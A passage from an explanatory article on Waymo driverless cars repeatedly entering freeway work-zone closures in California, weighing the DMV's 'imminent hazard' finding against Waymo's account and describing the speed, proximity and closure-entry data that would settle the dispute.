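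A fault shared by a whole fleet can also send several cars past the same crew, which an average crash rate doesn't reveal. Operators may be slow to contain such a fault. Infobae reports that the three entries of 9 November came three days after Waymo changed its operating limits to reduce its cars' exposure to freeway closures.

Near misses are also useful as warnings. Suppose that in 1 of every 100 entries into a closed work zone, a worker is in the car's path and too close for it to stop. A regulator who waited for a collision before acting would allow 100 entries on average, although the software made the same error each time. Acting on the early entries protects the worker who would otherwise be hit.

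However, a near miss is a much stronger warning when a car passes a few feet from a worker at 60 mph than when it clips the corner of an empty work zone. Waymo hasn't published how close its cars came to anyone.

California's DMV found that Waymo's freeway driving posed an "imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars had repeatedly entered zones where workers, vehicles and equipment were present, CBS News reported. Waymo replied that the encounters on US 101 involved no injuries or collisions. It told Chen that its recalls were "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach".

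The DMV's judgment about what could happen is compatible with Waymo's account of what had happened, but the two disagree on whether the entries form a pattern. The evidence favours the DMV on that point, since the entries continued after two rounds of corrections. It doesn't show how large the hazard is, though, and the DMV's public statements give no estimate. A restriction limited to freeways is therefore much easier to defend than one on the whole service would be.

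### Data that would settle the dispute

Waymo holds much of the missing evidence. It could publish its freeway miles and crashes separately, along with the number of closures its cars passed and entered under each software version. For each entry, it could add the car's speed, whether workers were present and how close the car came to them. If nearly all the entries were slow or far from any crew, the company's view would be much more convincing.

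Data on how often human drivers enter closures would have to come from another source. Road agencies could put cameras at a sample of freeway closures and count every vehicle that passed and every vehicle that drove in. The cameras would record human drivers and driverless cars at the same closures on the same nights, so differences between sites wouldn't distort the comparison. People may drive into closures so rarely that the agencies would need to film hundreds of sites. Many driverless cars would also have to pass those sites, and in California they can do that only with a trained person at the wheel while the ban lasts.
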